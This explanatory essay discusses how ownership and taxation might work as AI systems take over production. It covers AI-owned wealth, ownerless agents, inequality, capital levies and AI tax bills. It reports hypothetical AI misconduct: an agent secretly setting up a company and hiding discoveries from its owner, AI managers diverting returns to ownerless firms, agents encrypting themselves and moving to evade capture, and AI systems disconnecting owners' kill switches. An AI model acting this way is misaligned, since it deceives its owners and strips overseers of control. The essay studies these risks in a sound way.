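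Pueyo raises a similar objection in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had claimed that even a minute share of an astronomical GDP would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that if most of the growth were in virtual goods while food stayed scarce, food prices would climb and a minute share would buy very little. Hanson's scenario has a version of this problem. He expects billions of tiny robots to live in the space of a skyscraper and pay rents that most people couldn't afford, so people would live comfortably "somewhere", but probably not there.

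### Who would own the rest

Sharma's calculation sets the return on people's wealth equal to the growth of the total. Both can be 60% only if the owners as a group reinvest nearly everything they earn. If people spend 4%, some other owner must be spending less.

If every share ultimately belongs to a person, people own the whole machine economy. Scott Alexander took this view on Slate Star Codex when he called people the stockholders of last resort, although he also imagined "robot capitalists". If people spent 4% of their wealth, the total would grow by 56% instead of 60%, but the human share would stay at 100%. One person's share could fall only if another person's rose.

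If AI systems own part of the machine economy, earn the same return as people and spend nothing on consumption, the ratio of people's wealth to the AI systems' wealth falls by 4% a year. How long the human share takes to halve depends on where it starts.

| Human share at the start | Years until it halves |
|---|---|
| 100% | Never |
| 99% | 115 |
| 90% | 60 |
| 50% | 27 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 1% | 17 |

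The 17-year figure therefore applies to people who have already lost almost all of the machine economy. If people started out owning nearly all of it, AI systems would need about a century to overtake them through higher saving alone.

A difference in returns would shrink the human share much faster. If people earned 30% a year because they held the wrong assets, and AI systems earned 60%, the human share would fall from 90% to 45% in seven years instead of 60.

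The blogger Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives several reasons to expect such a gap. He compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. The best returns moved from farmland to factories and railways. Aristocrats could in principle have sold land and bought small stakes in all the new businesses, as an index fund does today. But most of the growth came from new firms, and many founders started with one factory or mine and used its profits to expand, so outsiders had little chance to invest.

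Beren also argues that investors can't capture all the value of projects they don't understand. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge nearly all of the surplus as rent. He had no such knowledge about a factory. Suppose an investor lends an AI system $100 for a project and expects it to return $130, but the AI system correctly predicts that it will return $150. If the AI system can own property, it keeps the extra $20 and can invest it in the next project.

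On this view, even a small leak of ownership to newcomers eventually dilutes the original owners, but it can take a very long time. If the original owners lose 1% of the economy in each round of investment, their share shrinks by 1% each time and takes 69 rounds to halve. Beren thinks the loss is probably more than 50% today, and at 50% the original share drops below 1% in seven rounds.

Hanson's account of robot wages suggests that the leak Beren describes could be small. If thousands of copies of the AI system could run the same project, the investor could ask for bids, and some copy would agree to keep $1 instead of $20. The leak requires AI systems that have information their rivals lack, or that agree not to undercut one another.

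The historical comparison is also limited because the industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people, as are the founders who dilute today's shareholders. Such turnover moves wealth between people, and the human total falls only if the newcomers are AI systems that can keep what they earn. Beren sees little direct economic incentive to build such independent systems. He expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or firms gradually granting more autonomy. He also thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, even as their share declined.

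### Wealth without a human owner

Wealth could leave human hands through a company with no human owners. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that American corporations need human directors, but the rules for limited liability companies, a more flexible kind of firm, leave a gap. Somebody could set one up, sign an operating agreement that binds it to a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Under a model law for US states, a company without members dissolves after 90 days, but its founder might be able to waive that rule in the agreement. The New York statute he cites lets the agreement set a different period. Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a company could lawfully continue.

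An agent could also lose its owner by accident. Fagan imagines a program that collects news stories from the internet, emails them to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the program would carry on as before. Some owners might erase the record on purpose. A tax-filing service with no traceable owner could avoid tax on its own profits, undercut its competitors and gradually replace them. The economist Tyler Cowen notes that agents can also create other agents without anybody telling them to, and suggests that nobody owns the new agents.

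Fagan disagrees and gives an example. A company called Parent owns a program that searches a patent database for gaps between inventions and drafts patents to fill them. Parent tells the program to make a profit. Without telling Parent, the program sets up a second company, Orphan, which sells medical software using some of the discoveries that the program has not reported.

Orphan has no people behind it, so today's law would probably not let it exist for long. If it did, Fagan would give Orphan to Parent under the doctrine of accession, which assigns a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A newborn calf, for example, belongs to the owner of the cow. He admits that the precedents fit badly, since Orphan doesn't need Parent the way a calf needs its mother. In the closest precedent, two owners' goods have been mixed together, and the owner of the more valuable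 input gets the result. Fagan judges that creating the program was worth more than anything it did later.

He proposes two rules for agents that nobody can trace. If the software runs on a server that only one person or company uses, that user should own it. If it runs in a large cloud provider's data centre, it should go to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody. If doing this would cost more than the agent is worth, governments or charities could offer bounties.

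These rules would keep many stray agents under human ownership without a new theory of property. But they would work worst on the most capable agents, which are also the ones that matter most. Such an agent could encrypt itself well, pay its hosting bills on time and move whenever somebody came close. A prize for breaking in could also tempt people to attack agents whose owners simply value their privacy.

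A few ownerless agents would not soon own much of the economy. If they began with a millionth as much wealth as people, earned the same return and spent nothing, they would take about 345 years to match people's wealth. If their return were 20 percentage points a year higher, perhaps because they avoided taxes, they would take less than 60 years. Their numbers could grow much faster if people kept abandoning agents, which is why Fagan worries about the tax advantage.

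Governments could also deliberately give AI systems property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, but this would let wealth leak from people to AI systems, as Beren describes. How much they accumulated would then depend on their pay. The robots Hanson describes have almost nothing left to save, but a few unusually thrifty or well-placed systems could still build large fortunes.

Some institutions already hold wealth that no person owns. A charitable foundation has trustees and beneficiaries but no shareholders. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect foundations to receive a growing share of income if they commit to spending slowly. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earned a 60% return and spent only the minimum would grow by 55% a year. If AI systems ran it and its stated purpose didn't require much spending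 on people, it would be hard to say whether its wealth belonged in the human share.

### Which people would own it

Even if the human share stayed at 100%, many people might own nothing. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans held no stocks in 2022, and that about a quarter had no wealth at all or owed more than they owned. In 2023, American households owned publicly traded stocks as follows:

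| Households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stocks |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest half | 1% |

Housing, mostly their own homes, makes up about half of what the poorest half own. Trammell and Patel doubt that cheap houses would gain much value from automation, because robot factories have no use for them. The land under them is worth little too. The median American house costs as much as more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

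Starting wealth would matter a great deal if wages disappeared. Suppose that living costs $20,000 a year and savings earn 60% a year, compounded continuously. A person with $33,300 could just about live on the returns. Someone who started with $50,000 would have $368,000 after five years of paying their living costs, while someone who started with $30,000 would run out of money in less than four years.

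Large investors might also earn higher returns than small ones. New firms often grow fastest while they are still private, and usually only founders, early employees and wealthy investors can buy shares in them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Economists mostly attribute this to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, which outsiders struggle to value and which lose value if the firm discloses them. If large investors earned 60% a year and small investors 50%, compounded continuously, a large investor's dollar would be worth 2.7 times as much as a small investor's after ten years.

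Something similar might happen between countries. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones over the past 75 years, largely because imported equipment made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to stop once machines can run without workers. A country's income per person would then depend mainly on how much capital its people owned at the start. Natural resources would help some countries, but these resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

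In the past, accumulating capital limited its own effect on inequality. Extra machines, like the baker's second oven, were worth little without extra workers, so more capital lowered returns and raised wages. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this limit. If the richest people also saved the most, their share would keep growing. Over a long enough time, nearly everything would belong to people who started out rich, saved persistently and took the right amount of risk.

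The Kelly rule gives the right amount to stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time. Somebody who stakes half their wealth each time will probably end up poorer over many bets, even though every bet is favourable. An AI system that could own property might follow such a rule more consistently than any family. One of Trammell and Patel's readers, citing Beren, gave a different reason to expect capital to end up with AI systems instead of the heirs of today's rich, namely that AI systems would know more than people about the new forms of capital.

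Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that Trammell and Patel jump to an extreme case in which workers receive none of the economy's income. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital to keep growing without limit. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers the value machines lose each year and the reward savers want for waiting. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer models make it obsolete, and that savers might want 3%. For capital to grow without limit, returns would then have to stay above 33% a year forever. If they fell below that, capital might stop growing when its share of income was 70% or 80%.

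Binder's growth rate of 0.59 would exceed that threshold at first. Scarce land could eventually push returns below it, so Albrecht has a good case that the extreme outcome isn't inevitable. But even with a 70% capital share, owners would receive most of the income, and the richest tenth of American households hold 93% of publicly traded stocks. Albrecht measures inequality by the split between labour and capital, which he admits is a big assumption, so he says little about how unequally people own capital. He also argues that as long as workers still matter, the capital taxes that Trammell and Patel favour would lower wages.

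People could try to get a stake in the machine economy before they needed one. IZA World of Labor's article *Who owns the robots rules the world* recommends that workers own shares in their firms, hold stock options or take part of their pay from profits. Hanson's *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* instead proposes that a seller split a mixture of stocks, bonds and property into two claims. Workers would buy the claim that pays out only if robots take most jobs within a set period, and investors would buy the one that pays out only if they don't.

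If the first claim on $100 of assets sold for $10, a worker could buy $4,000 of these claims and, if the robots came, receive assets that cost $40,000 today. That would be enough to live on in the example above. But the claims would become more expensive as the event became more likely, and people with no savings would struggle to find even $4,000. Payment would also depend on how the event was defined. Under one definition Hanson suggests, labour force participation would have to fall from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, so the claims would pay nothing after a slower decline.

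### Owners who are slower than their firms

People might lose practical control of the machine economy long before they lost legal ownership of it, and shares are worth little if their owners can't make a company pay them. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do, and somebody who owns small stakes in hundreds of companies has little reason to study any one of them. Beren expects this gap to widen when AI systems run companies, because the systems would think faster, coordinate better and work in industries that investors barely understood. If they thought a thousand times faster than people, they could do six weeks of thinking while shareholders discussed a proposal for an hour.

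Managers could reduce human ownership without stealing a company outright. If they diverted a tenth of a 60% return to ownerless firms like Orphan, people would lose 6 percentage points a year, more than the 4% they spend. A small human share would then halve in about seven years instead of 17. Owners could hire AI auditors that worked as fast as the managers, but they would then have to trust the auditors.

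In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson argues that people would be fairly safe if robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves. He compares people to someone choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the inhabitants to respect their property.

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he explains why the law might hold. Everybody else could agree today to dispossess retirees, or everyone over 100, but this would be hard to organise, and each participant would worry about being next. Retirees also have friends, relatives and business partners who would warn them and resist. He therefore wants robots to live, lend and trade through the same institutions as people.

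But a machine economy that exchanged little with people would lack many of those ties. Shared ownership could be an exception. If machine firms held shares in one another through the same registers and courts as people, cancelling human shares would make other shareholders worry about their own. They would worry less if the cancellation clearly applied only to people. Governments have often seized foreigners' property without threatening their own citizens' property.

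*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that the law protects weak owners only while a majority, weighted by power, remains committed to enforcing it. That commitment might survive the arrival of much more powerful machines if it comes from incentives that any group of agents would face, but it might not if it depends on human empathy or conformism.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, are less fatalistic. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which here includes robots that can do physical work.) They note that developed countries already support many people whose labour earns little, especially the elderly. Taxpayers keep funding this support partly because the legal system punishes tax evasion, and this could continue after automation. But they understand why people might want a stronger guarantee. Shares with voting rights give their owners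 more control than a monthly government payment does, and direct control over equipment gives even more.

Their most extreme option is to give every citizen some machines with a "kill switch", which would let the owner redirect them, shut them down or destroy them. Switching off machines would be the owners' equivalent of a strike, and it would be dangerous if the machines ran essential services.

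The switches would be less powerful in a fast-growing economy. If people turned off a tenth of all machines and output fell by a tenth, an economy that doubled every year would recover in about eight weeks. People would have more leverage with switches on power stations or chip plants, which take longer to replace, as long as the AI systems maintaining the equipment couldn't disconnect the switches.

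## How taxes and public funds could tap machine output

A government could tax machine output and share the money with people who own no machines. Today's tax systems are badly suited to this because they rely heavily on taxing labour, and robots earn no wages. In the US, about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxing labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

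In their longer paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood work out what a government should tax instead. Their answer differs between the stage when wages shrink and the later stage when machines also use most of the output.

### Taxing what people buy

Higher tax rates on wages can't make up for disappearing wages, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. If labour earns a share s of output, and ε measures how strongly people's work responds to their after-tax pay, then

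maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Suppose ε is 0.5. When labour earns two-thirds of output, taxes on wages can raise up to half of output. When labour earns 10%, they can raise at most 9.5% of output. Governments in the United States collect about 25% of GDP, and wage taxes alone could not raise that much if labour's share fell below about 29%. Output might have grown so much by then that wage taxes still raised as many dollars as today, but they would not capture most of the growth.

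A consumption tax, such as a sales tax, applies to spending no matter where the money came from. Korinek and Lockwood show that a steady tax on all consumption has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. If the tax is 25%, somebody with $100 of savings can buy $80 worth of goods, as if the government had taken a fifth of the savings. If they wait until the $100 has grown to $200, they can buy $160 worth, which is still a fifth less than they could buy without the tax. So the tax gives them no reason to spend early.

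A yearly tax on investment returns discourages saving, and much more so when returns are high. At a return of 60% a year, $100 grows to about $11,000 in ten years. A 20% tax on each year's return cuts that to about $5,000. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to rely on consumption taxes in the first stage and to tax ordinary returns on capital only as a fallback.

In a model without wages, a government could make people's consumption almost equal by setting an extremely high consumption tax and paying everyone the same amount. In practice, people would evade the tax or avoid it by making more things at home. Household robots that cooked, sewed and did repairs would make it easier to produce things at home.

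A consumption tax could pay for today's government long after machines had started to absorb most of the output. In the example of the machine firms that doubled three times, GDP rose from 100 to 420 and people's consumption from 68 to 88. Raising 25 would take a 37% tax on consumption at the start and a 28% tax at the end, but raising 25% of the larger GDP would take a tax of about 119%. The main weakness of a consumption tax in the second stage is therefore that it fails to share the growth.

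Taxes on company profits wouldn't fill the gap in their present form, because companies can deduct the cost of equipment. Suppose a machine firm earns 60 and spends all of it on new machines. If the law lets it deduct the whole cost at once, its taxable profit is zero and stays at zero for as long as the firm reinvests everything. *The future of tax policy* warns that AI systems running companies by themselves might reinvest in this way.

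### How much to harvest

The remaining option is to tax the machines themselves. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, because anything people take now can't grow into more later.

In their model, a single AI entity owns all the capital. It could represent AI systems that accumulate resources for their own goals, or a few rich owners who already have everything they want. The entity spends a fixed share of its resources on its own purposes and invests the rest. Each year the government takes a share τ of the capital left after this spending, and people live on the revenue. After t years,

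revenue = τ × (1 − τ)^t × what the capital would have been without the levy

The model measures people's satisfaction by the logarithm of their consumption, so 1% more consumption is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log of revenue = log τ + t × log(1 − τ) + log of the untaxed capital

The growth rate of the machines affects only the last term, which the government can't change. The best levy therefore doesn't depend on it.

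People also care less about later years. If each year counts for 96% as much as the one before, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 4%, the average year that people care about is 24 years away. A small increase in τ raises the first term by 1/τ for each unit of increase and lowers the second, on average, by 24/(1 − τ). At the best levy, the gain and the loss are equal:

1/τ = 24 / (1 − τ), so τ = 1/25 = 4%

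The same steps work for other discount rates, and the best levy always equals the share by which people discount the future each year. Faster growth raises the reward for leaving capital in place, but it also makes people richer later, so they need the extra revenue less. With logarithmic utility, these two effects cancel, so the best levy doesn't depend on the growth rate.

Suppose the machines are worth 100 and grow by 60% a year before tax.

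| Year | Revenue from a 4% levy | Revenue from a 30% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | 14 | 42 |
| 8 | 81 | 66 |
| 10 | 190 | 83 |

The lower levy brings in more each year from the eighth year on, and more in total from the tenth. It lengthens the machine economy's doubling time by less than two months, from about 18 months to 19, while the 30% levy lengthens it to six years. As with the steel and robots, people can take so much that the stock of machines shrinks, which would happen with any levy above 37.5%.

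The 4% depends heavily on the logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood think real people probably dislike uneven consumption more than the logarithm implies. Using a common estimate of that dislike, they find the best levy is about 11% if the capital can grow by 20% a year. The same formula gives about 23% if it can grow by 60%. For an economy growing as fast as Binder expects, 4% could be much too low.

The model also assumes that people have no other income, that the entity invests the same share whatever the levy, and that it can't move or hide its capital. It further assumes that land never runs out and that the government passes on everything it collects.

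### Who can afford to wait

Somebody who expects to die within seven years would receive more every year from the 30% levy. The model can account for short lives through the discount rate. A person with a 10% chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 85-year-old, would value each year 86.4% as much as the one before (0.96 × 0.9), so the best levy for that person is 13.6%. The 4% levy suits an imaginary average person and doesn't settle how to divide the revenue between people who are old now and people born later.

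Poor people have another reason to object. If they needed 10 a year to survive, the 4% levy would raise too little in the first three years, only 4, then 6, then 9. The government could instead take 10 in each of those years and then switch to 4%. Revenue would be 13.1 instead of 14.5 in the fourth year and about 10% lower in every later year. That loss is small compared with keeping people alive, so fast growth is a poor reason to make people in need wait.

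In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), the economist Matthew Weinzierl says that taxing capital is less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits, and in a world of abundance somewhat slower investment would be a minor concern. He worries more about people who have lost their occupations. Their model gives everyone the same payment, whereas he would use some of the revenue to subsidise work that people find meaningful but pays little or nothing today.

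### What each tax would hit

Most proposed AI taxes fall on one visible part of the technology. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by whether they tax something people consume or something producers use.

| Tax | What it hits | When it fits | Main weakness in a machine economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on consumers | AI services people buy | Wages are shrinking | Misses sales between machine firms |
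| Compute tax | Chips and data centres | Machines absorb most output | Misses mines, factories and power stations |
| Robot tax | Robots | Machines absorb most output | Firms can use machines that don't count as robots |
| Land and resource tax | Income from things in fixed supply | Any time | Raises little unless these become scarce |
| Levy on all machine capital | Everything machine firms own | Machines absorb most output | Firms may move, and somebody has to value the machines |

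A fixed charge per token would soon exceed the price of the token, because the price at a given level of performance has been falling by about 97% a year. A charge of 50 cents on tokens that cost $5 is a 10% tax. If the same tokens cost 15 cents a year later, the same charge is a tax of more than 300%. A tax set as a percentage of the price would stay in proportion as the price falls.

Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax, because taxes on sales between firms pile up. If five firms in a chain each pay 3% on everything they sell, and their costs are mostly what they bought from the firm before, the final price rises by about 16%. The firms could avoid most of that by merging. But in a closed loop every buyer is a business, so a tax with this exemption would raise nothing.

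Robot and compute taxes would reach producers, but robots and data centres make up only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix of industries. Robots are also hard to define. "What counts as one robot?" asks Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Korinek and Lockwood expect both taxes to do harm as long as people still depend on wages, because the taxes would discourage useful investment. They make an exception for taxes that steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but these can work only until labour has lost most of its value.

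Another argument for taxing robots and tokens, described by the labour-law blog OnLabor, is that employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on machines. Companies can deduct the cost of both, so payroll tax is the clearest difference in how they are taxed. Lowering it would also reduce the bias towards machines, but would cost the government revenue.

A tax on land income doesn't reduce the amount of land. Korinek and Lockwood put radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate in the same group, though a heavy tax on minerals could discourage people from looking for more. If machines worth 100 earn 60 a year, and land and minerals earn about 5% of all income, as they do now, that share is about 3. Taxing nearly all of it would raise almost as much in the first year as the 4% levy on machines, without making any machine less profitable. Land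 also can't be moved abroad, and a tax on it would raise more if machine firms began to run short of land.

### Shares instead of taxes

A government can also own part of the machine economy. Alaska puts some of its oil income into a permanent fund and pays its residents a yearly dividend. Norway invests its oil income in foreign shares, bonds and property, and aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, roughly what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. Both governments already controlled the oil, but private investors own the AI companies, so a government would have to buy the shares, take them or persuade the companies to give them up.

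If a government bought $100 billion of shares and their value grew by 60% a year, they would be worth $11 trillion after ten years. But it would have to buy before other investors expected such growth, because their expectations would raise the price. Korinek and Lockwood value public funds mainly as insurance. The shares would probably gain value if AI replaced most workers and wage tax revenue shrank. If AI stalled, the government would keep collecting wage taxes and earn a modest return on the fund.

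Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A board of seven, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders gives the fund's size as $7 trillion in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill allows yearly spending of 5% of the fund's average value, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. That matches Sanders's estimate of the first dividends.

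The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and firms that reinvested all their profits would pay none. Half the votes would put the board in a strong position to demand dividends. In a machine economy, that voting power matters more than the 5% rule.

In theory, a one-time tax on existing capital does less damage than a yearly tax, because investors can't undo what they have already built. But Korinek and Lockwood don't consider it practical. It looks like expropriation, and investors who feared a second one-time tax would build less.

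President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that in June 2026 no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a stake of that size. At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $42 billion, or $125 per American. That is far too little to live on, although it could become substantial if the company grew for years at the rates discussed here.

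*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies give a public fund 1% to 5% of their equity in return for large research grants, public computing or government contracts.

AI companies could also make windfall commitments, voluntary promises to share exceptional gains. Suppose a company promises a fifth of any yearly profit above $500 billion. If it deducts the cost of new machines and reports little profit, it owes nothing. The largest profits might also go to mining companies or chip makers that never made a promise. A pledge of shares would not depend on reported profit, but it still wouldn't capture gains at companies that pledged nothing.

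### Proposals by late 2026

US tax law currently favours AI investment. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Many data centres also get state sales tax exemptions and local property tax cuts.

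The most detailed token tax is in the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in the House in 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was higher, while unemployment was at or below 5%. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. In an interview on TaxProf Blog, a supporter explains that charging the higher amount stops companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

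Korinek and McKelvey estimate that $164 billion of AI services were sold in the United States in 2025. At 3%, the tax would have raised at most about $5 billion on those sales. The bill also covers some transactions between affiliated companies. A machine economy would need such a rule on a much larger scale, because its firms could otherwise avoid the tax by trading within a single corporate group.

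Other proposals would tax physical inputs. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Energy use is hard to hide, but the American AI sector spent only about $12 billion on electricity in 2025, so even a tax that doubled the bill would raise little for now. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed changing the tax rules for data centres and adding an excise tax, with some of the money going to displaced workers.

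The Tax Foundation advises against designing taxes for extreme AI scenarios. But it favours shifting taxes towards consumption, as Korinek and Lockwood also advise for the first stage. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) argue that any fixed policy is fragile as long as nobody knows whether AI will replace workers or help them.

The House bill partly meets that objection by tying its rates to unemployment. But the official unemployment rate counts only people looking for work, so if millions gave up looking, the tax rate could fall just as the need for the money grew. It would be better to tie the tax rate to labour's share of income.

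Britain and France already tax some of the revenue of large digital platforms, though they designed those taxes for search engines, social media and online marketplaces. Bloomberg Government reports that lawmakers in several countries want to tax AI but are struggling to define what they would tax.

### Firms that move and agents nobody owns

Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if the United States taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". The harvesting model assumes that firms don't move abroad, but the same numbers show how strong the incentive to move would be. After ten years, a firm that pays a 4% annual levy has a third less capital than an identical firm that pays nothing, so it would gain by moving abroad even if the move cost it up to a third of its capital. With a 30% annual levy, it would gain even if it lost 97%.

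Firms that stayed put would lose ground slowly at the lower rate. An untaxed country that started with 1% of the world's machine capital would need about 113 years to catch up with the rest of the world through faster growth alone at that rate, compared with 13 years if the rest of the world charged 30%. The main threat to a low levy is therefore that firms relocate. Trained models are easy to move, chips are harder, and mines and power stations can hardly be moved at all, although a firm can build its next power station elsewhere.

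One remedy is to tax companies where their customers are. Syed and colleagues propose dividing the right to tax AI agents among countries based partly on where people use the agents and where the revenue arises. This suits AI services sold to the public, but it would raise little extra tax from a robot factory whose customers are mines and steelworks in the same low-tax country.

Korinek and Lockwood want countries to coordinate. More than 130 countries set a partial precedent in 2021, when they agreed in principle to tax the profits of large multinationals at 15% or more. A levy on machine capital would need a similar agreement on a different tax base, but each country would gain by staying out while the others joined.

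Another problem is that some agents may have no owner to tax. Syed and colleagues would give every agent a digital record naming the company that benefits from it, and that company would pay the tax. This fails if the record names no one, as with the ownerless tax-filing service that Fagan imagines.

The government could instead collect from whoever sells the agent its computing or electricity. An agent can hide its owner, but it has to run on hardware at a physical address. This is a better reason for a compute tax than any in the current bills. The tax would still miss agents that had their own data centres in a country that didn't cooperate.

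### Whether the state would share the money

A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to work. If machines supplied the revenue, that reason would weaken, and a strike would cost the government little. The harvesting model leaves this out because its government cares only about people's consumption. If officials kept half of the revenue every year, a 4% levy would still be best for people, but people would receive 2 in the first year instead of 4.

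Officials might also be more impatient than the public. A government that had a one-in-five chance of losing power each year, and did not care what happened afterward, would prefer a levy of about 23%, by the same calculation as for the 85-year-old.

Weinzierl argues that taxing the people who gain most raises money and also helps everyone else accept the economic system as legitimate. He expects governments to want that acceptance even more when the owners of AI have become enormously rich. His argument is persuasive for democracies and for any government whose police and officials are still people, but weaker for rulers who could replace those people with machines.

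Even popular payments are insecure if politicians have to approve them every year. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Some proposals would instead give people shares in their own names, which would make the income harder to cut.

Weinzierl asks why AI systems would "allow" us to tax them if people no longer controlled them, and he doubts that taxation would mean much in that world. If people thought they might lose the power to tax, they would have reason to tax more while they still could. In the model, a 10% risk each year of losing that power would raise the best levy from 4% to 13.6%, assuming people had some fixed income to fall back on afterwards.
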